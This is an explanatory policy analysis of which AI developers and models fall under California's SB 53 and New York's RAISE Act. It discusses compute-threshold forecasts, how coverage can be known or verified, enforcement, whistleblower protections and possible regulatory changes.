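Mistral, the leading French developer, is also probably below the threshold. It reported training Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 chips, which have the same rated speed as H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take about two years and eight months to perform 10^26 operations. A rough chip count can rule out a large run even when the developer hasn't disclosed how much data it used.

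Start-ups with a lot of money and few products are the hardest companies to classify. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, enough to pay for many training runs of 10^26 operations. If it has started one, it is probably a frontier developer in the lower tier, and the public might learn nothing through the law until the company releases the model.

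### How many models will pass the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated with 90% confidence that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. When the paper was published in April 2025, Grok 3 was the only model that Epoch AI put above that threshold.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar projection. It estimated the size of each year's largest training run from trends in spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that the sizes of other models relative to the largest would be distributed roughly as they have been since 2010. As the largest runs grow, more of the smaller models also pass any fixed threshold.

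| Start of year | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The same report projected about 10 models by 2026. The public record shows far fewer, with two fairly solid estimates, a speculative one for Claude Opus 4 and the hardware report about Astra. Crowell & Moring wrote in mid-2026 that "only a handful" of models exceeded the threshold, but the law firm probably relied on the same incomplete estimates. The forecasts therefore can't be judged yet. It seems quite possible that the five leading developers will reach the conservative figure for 2027, which would take only two qualifying runs each. Reaching the median would take six each, unless other companies contributed, and that is less likely because developers have recently favored experiments and later training over very large initial training runs.

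Even a correct forecast would not show how many reports the laws will require or how many companies they will regulate. Epoch AI counts each new large training run once and ignores later versions built on it, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a substantially modified version needs its own transparency report, so a dozen large training runs could require several dozen reports. The number of regulated companies may grow slowly, since the same few developers could account for most of the models.

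Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that changes as the technology advances, like the one Hooker proposed. Their median forecast was that a law covering every model whose training compute was within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would add only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload steady. Applying this threshold would require knowing the size of the largest run, and the most recent public figure is from July 2025.

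## Can developers and outsiders tell who is covered?

California lawmakers wanted people outside a company to be able to check whether SB 53 covers it. Section 22757.14(b), in the text that AGORA archives, lists what the Department of Technology must consider before it recommends changes to the definitions. The list includes three practical tests:

- Can a person know, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether the law will apply?
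- How complex is it to work out whether the law covers a person or a model?
- Can anyone other than the developer verify the answer?

A definition can do badly on one of these and still be acceptable, because the act only tells the department to aim for good results. But if a federal statute or regulation defines the same terms, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The federal order of June 2026 probably doesn't trigger this duty, since an executive order is neither a statute nor a regulation. The order's method would also do badly on the practical tests, because officials identify models by classified testing, which developers can't predict before training and outsiders can't check afterwards.

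The table applies the tests to the measures in the three bills.

| Measure | Can a developer know before training? | Is it simple to work out? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the original run | Yes, from the planned model and data | Yes | Roughly, if the developer publishes enough |
| Later training | Only as far as the developer has planned it | Less so, because some terms are disputed | Hardly at all |
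| Training cost | Mostly, under SB 1047's rule on prices | No | Less well than operations |
| Distillation, 2025 RAISE text | No | No | Hardly at all |
| Revenue | Not always | Yes, apart from affiliates | Yes for listed companies, often not for private ones |

### Knowing before training or release

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 40 trillion tokens, using 300 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb from the first section, the original run will take 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If reinforcement learning then makes up a quarter of the total, the model ends at 9.6 × 10^25, below the threshold. If it makes up a third, the total is 1.08 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. The developer may not know which will happen until it sees how well the reinforcement learning is working.

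Updates after release make this harder. If a developer stops training at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and then adds 3 × 10^24 in each monthly update, the second update takes the model over the threshold. The developer therefore needs to keep a running total, but it can still work out whether each version is over the threshold before deploying it. The statutory test mentions deployment as well as training, so the cumulative count satisfies it reasonably well.

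A developer can also be unsure at the start of a training run whether its revenue will put it in the upper tier. A company that begins training in October 2027 and releases the model in March 2028 will be in that tier at release if its 2027 revenue exceeded $500 million. If, when training starts, it expects 2027 revenue of about $490 million, it can't be certain which report it will owe.

Coverage was hardest to determine for distilled models. Under the 2025 RAISE rule, summarised in A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), it depended partly on the teacher model's training and abilities. A company distilling a competitor's model could plan its own computing, but it might never learn how many operations the teacher's training took or what it cost. Nobody could compare the two models' abilities until the distilled model existed.

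### Building on someone else's model

A cumulative count can also depend on another company's records. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, points out that businesses fine-tuning an open-weight model, and regulators, may not know whether the original training run exceeded 10^26 operations. His example is Qwen, whose training compute Alibaba did not disclose.

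Outsiders can estimate the compute used to train Qwen2.5's open models from published figures. Alibaba reports using up to 18 trillion training tokens, and the largest open model has 72 billion parameters. The original run therefore took at most about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a twelfth of the threshold. Compute is harder to estimate for a base model whose developer publishes neither number, or publishes nothing about a long round of reinforcement learning.

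Curl worries that Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, could technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. On the better reading of SB 53 it wouldn't, because a company has to use more than 10^26 operations of its own. The original model's undisclosed training compute matters more to a company that is already a frontier developer and releases a product built on a rival's weights. That company must publish a transparency report if the original training and its own further training together exceed the threshold, and it may have no way to find out whether they do.

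A developer that honestly doesn't know it is covered has no clear defence under SB 53. The law excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but not a failure to publish a required report. A court could be lenient, since the size of any penalty depends on the severity of the violation, but a cautious developer would publish the report.

Curl also suggests adding the teacher's compute to a distilled model's total, but admits that it would be hard to trace. Secrecy is one reason, and another is that web pages now contain a lot of text written by chatbots, so a model trained on ordinary web data learns from many other models' outputs. A rule would have to distinguish deliberate distillation from this accidental kind, or nearly every new model's total would include the operations used to train the largest models.

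### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can estimate the number of operations in a model's original training run from the chips used, the training time or published model details, with errors that range from a factor of 3 to more than 30. Estimates of training cost can be further off because rental prices for the same chip varied by a factor of two in 2025. If an estimate of operations is off by a factor of three, the cost estimate could be off by a factor of six.

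Revenue is much easier to check at companies listed on an American stock exchange, which publish audited accounts every year. A private laboratory usually doesn't have to publish its accounts, so outsiders may have only press reports of annualized revenue. They may not know who controls the company either. New York's disclosure statements will help a little, because under the text from the New York State Senate, a privately held large frontier developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. But a company that denies being covered won't file a statement.

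The laws don't require developers to publish a model's training compute, the number an outsider most needs. SB 53's list of contents for a transparency report runs from the developer's contact details to restrictions on the model's use, and large frontier developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and related steps. The list doesn't include training compute, or the parameters, tokens, chips and training time from which someone could calculate it. New York has the same list, which Public.Law reproduces in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. The published risk frameworks don't have to include training compute either.

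A developer could voluntarily publish its count of training operations, and SB 53 encourages disclosures beyond the minimum. But it also lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, so the public might not see the count even if the act required it. The developer would have to describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for a number that was never in the document, so it doesn't specifically require anyone to keep a record of training operations.

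*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering the government to verify their claims. On coverage, the act relies much more on trust than on verification, because no California agency routinely receives an operation count and developers don't have to notify the state when they cross the threshold.

### If a company claims to be below the threshold

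Suppose California's Attorney General suspects that a company has trained a frontier model, and the company replies that it used only 9 × 10^25 operations. Public estimates of the training compute might justify an investigation, but they would be weak evidence at trial. In a civil case, the state would normally have to show that the total more likely than not exceeded 10^26.

Take an outside estimate of 2 × 10^26. If its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold depends on Epoch AI's grade for the estimate:

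| Grade | 90% range | Chance of being above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | 85% |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | 69% |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 | 63% |

All three probabilities are above 50%, but any estimate centred above the threshold would give that result, even if the evidence for it were poor. A court would want the company's own records, which the Attorney General can subpoena during an investigation or demand in a lawsuit. Training logs normally show how many chips ran and for how long, and a cloud company's bills could confirm the chip-hours. With those records, the dispute would shift from measurement to legal questions, such as whether attempts in reinforcement learning count.

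SB 1047 would have put the state in a better position by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers using enough computing to train a covered model. SB 53 has no such requirement. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring. These audits could expose a miscounted model at a company that accepts it is covered, if the auditor checks the count, but they won't help with a company that denies being covered.

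An employee could also alert the state, but SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who schedules the chips probably knows the operation count better than anyone on the safety team, but may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and according to the committee's analysis, contractors lost their protection.

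SB 53's whistleblower protections also apply only if the employer is a frontier developer, which may itself be in dispute. An employee who reports a suspected violation could lose them if the true compute total turns out to be 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. California's general whistleblower law would still protect employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation, and SB 53 expressly preserves that law for those outside its special category.

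A developer that lied about how many operations it used to train a model might not break SB 53's ban on false statements, because that number is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk or about the developer's own risk framework. The state could more easily argue that the developer failed to publish required documents. The state would also have to prove that the developer's revenue was above $500 million, because the act's civil penalties don't apply to smaller developers.

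Large companies have little to gain from such a lie, because most of them already publish safety documents. Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI released a governance framework in May 2026 designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. A company that accepts the laws in general could still disagree with a state about whether one of its smaller models is covered.

### Disputes since January 2026

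Since SB 53 took effect, there seems to have been no public dispute over whether it covers a particular model or company. This is only weak evidence that the definition is clear, because a rival or campaign group would have trouble making a specific complaint without knowing how many computing operations were used to train a model, and only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalties.

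A complaint could also exist without the public knowing. Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of these reports, but only with anonymised and combined information. The summary might show that employees had complained, but not whether any complaint was about coverage.

### California's review of the definitions

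Before its first review, the California Department of Technology used its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page to invite anyone to comment on each of the three definitions through an online form. The department said it would consider only comments received before 1 June 2026, and it planned information sessions to explain the process.

The department told respondents on the form not to include confidential or proprietary information, because it might publish their answers with their names. That makes the consultation more open but discourages companies from supplying the most useful evidence, such as how many operations they used to train their recent models and how much of that total came from later training. No submissions seem to have been published, so it isn't clear what respondents proposed.

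California's register of agency reports listed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* as of 7 August 2026, almost five months before the deadline of 1 January 2027. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition itself by the same date, according to a summary on LegiPlex.

Before the department opened the consultation, Curl proposed that it keep the cumulative count but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, so that the law would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He says the department can update the definition, but it can only recommend a change to the legislature. His test would also be harder to apply than the present one, because someone would have to decide how much AI development is substantial, and outsiders can't easily see how a large company divides its staff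 and spending.

A fixed number of operations is simpler, but Arnold and Bernardo warned that it is likely to go out of date. The department may therefore have to accept a more complicated definition to keep the law aimed at the frontier. In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors still treated the choice of which companies to cover as an open question. They expect it to be one of several early decisions that shape how California manages AI risks for years.

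The simplest improvement would be to require developers to report each large model's operation count to the state in confidence. Officials could then check coverage without making trade secrets public. But the act directs the department to make recommendations only about the three definitions, so a new reporting duty, which wouldn't change any of them, falls outside its formal task.

### What New York could require

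New York's office in the Department of Financial Services has more power to get operation counts. It could ask for them under section 1428, which lets it decide what information a large frontier developer must include in its disclosure statement, or under section 1429, which lets it consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency.

Such a rule would be most useful for companies that already accept they are covered. To see which models need transparency reports, the office could ask these companies to list their large models and the computing operations used to train each one, including later training. It could also ask whether and how they counted the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A developer might object to reporting on models below the threshold because the act regulates only frontier models, but the office could answer that it needs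 those counts to apply the definition.

If a company doesn't file, the office can impose the penalty of $1,000 a day only after notice and a hearing, where the company could contest its count. The penalty clause applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, but the act never defines that term. It defines only "large frontier developer" and "frontier model". Lawmakers almost certainly meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and the office could say so in a rule before a company argues otherwise.
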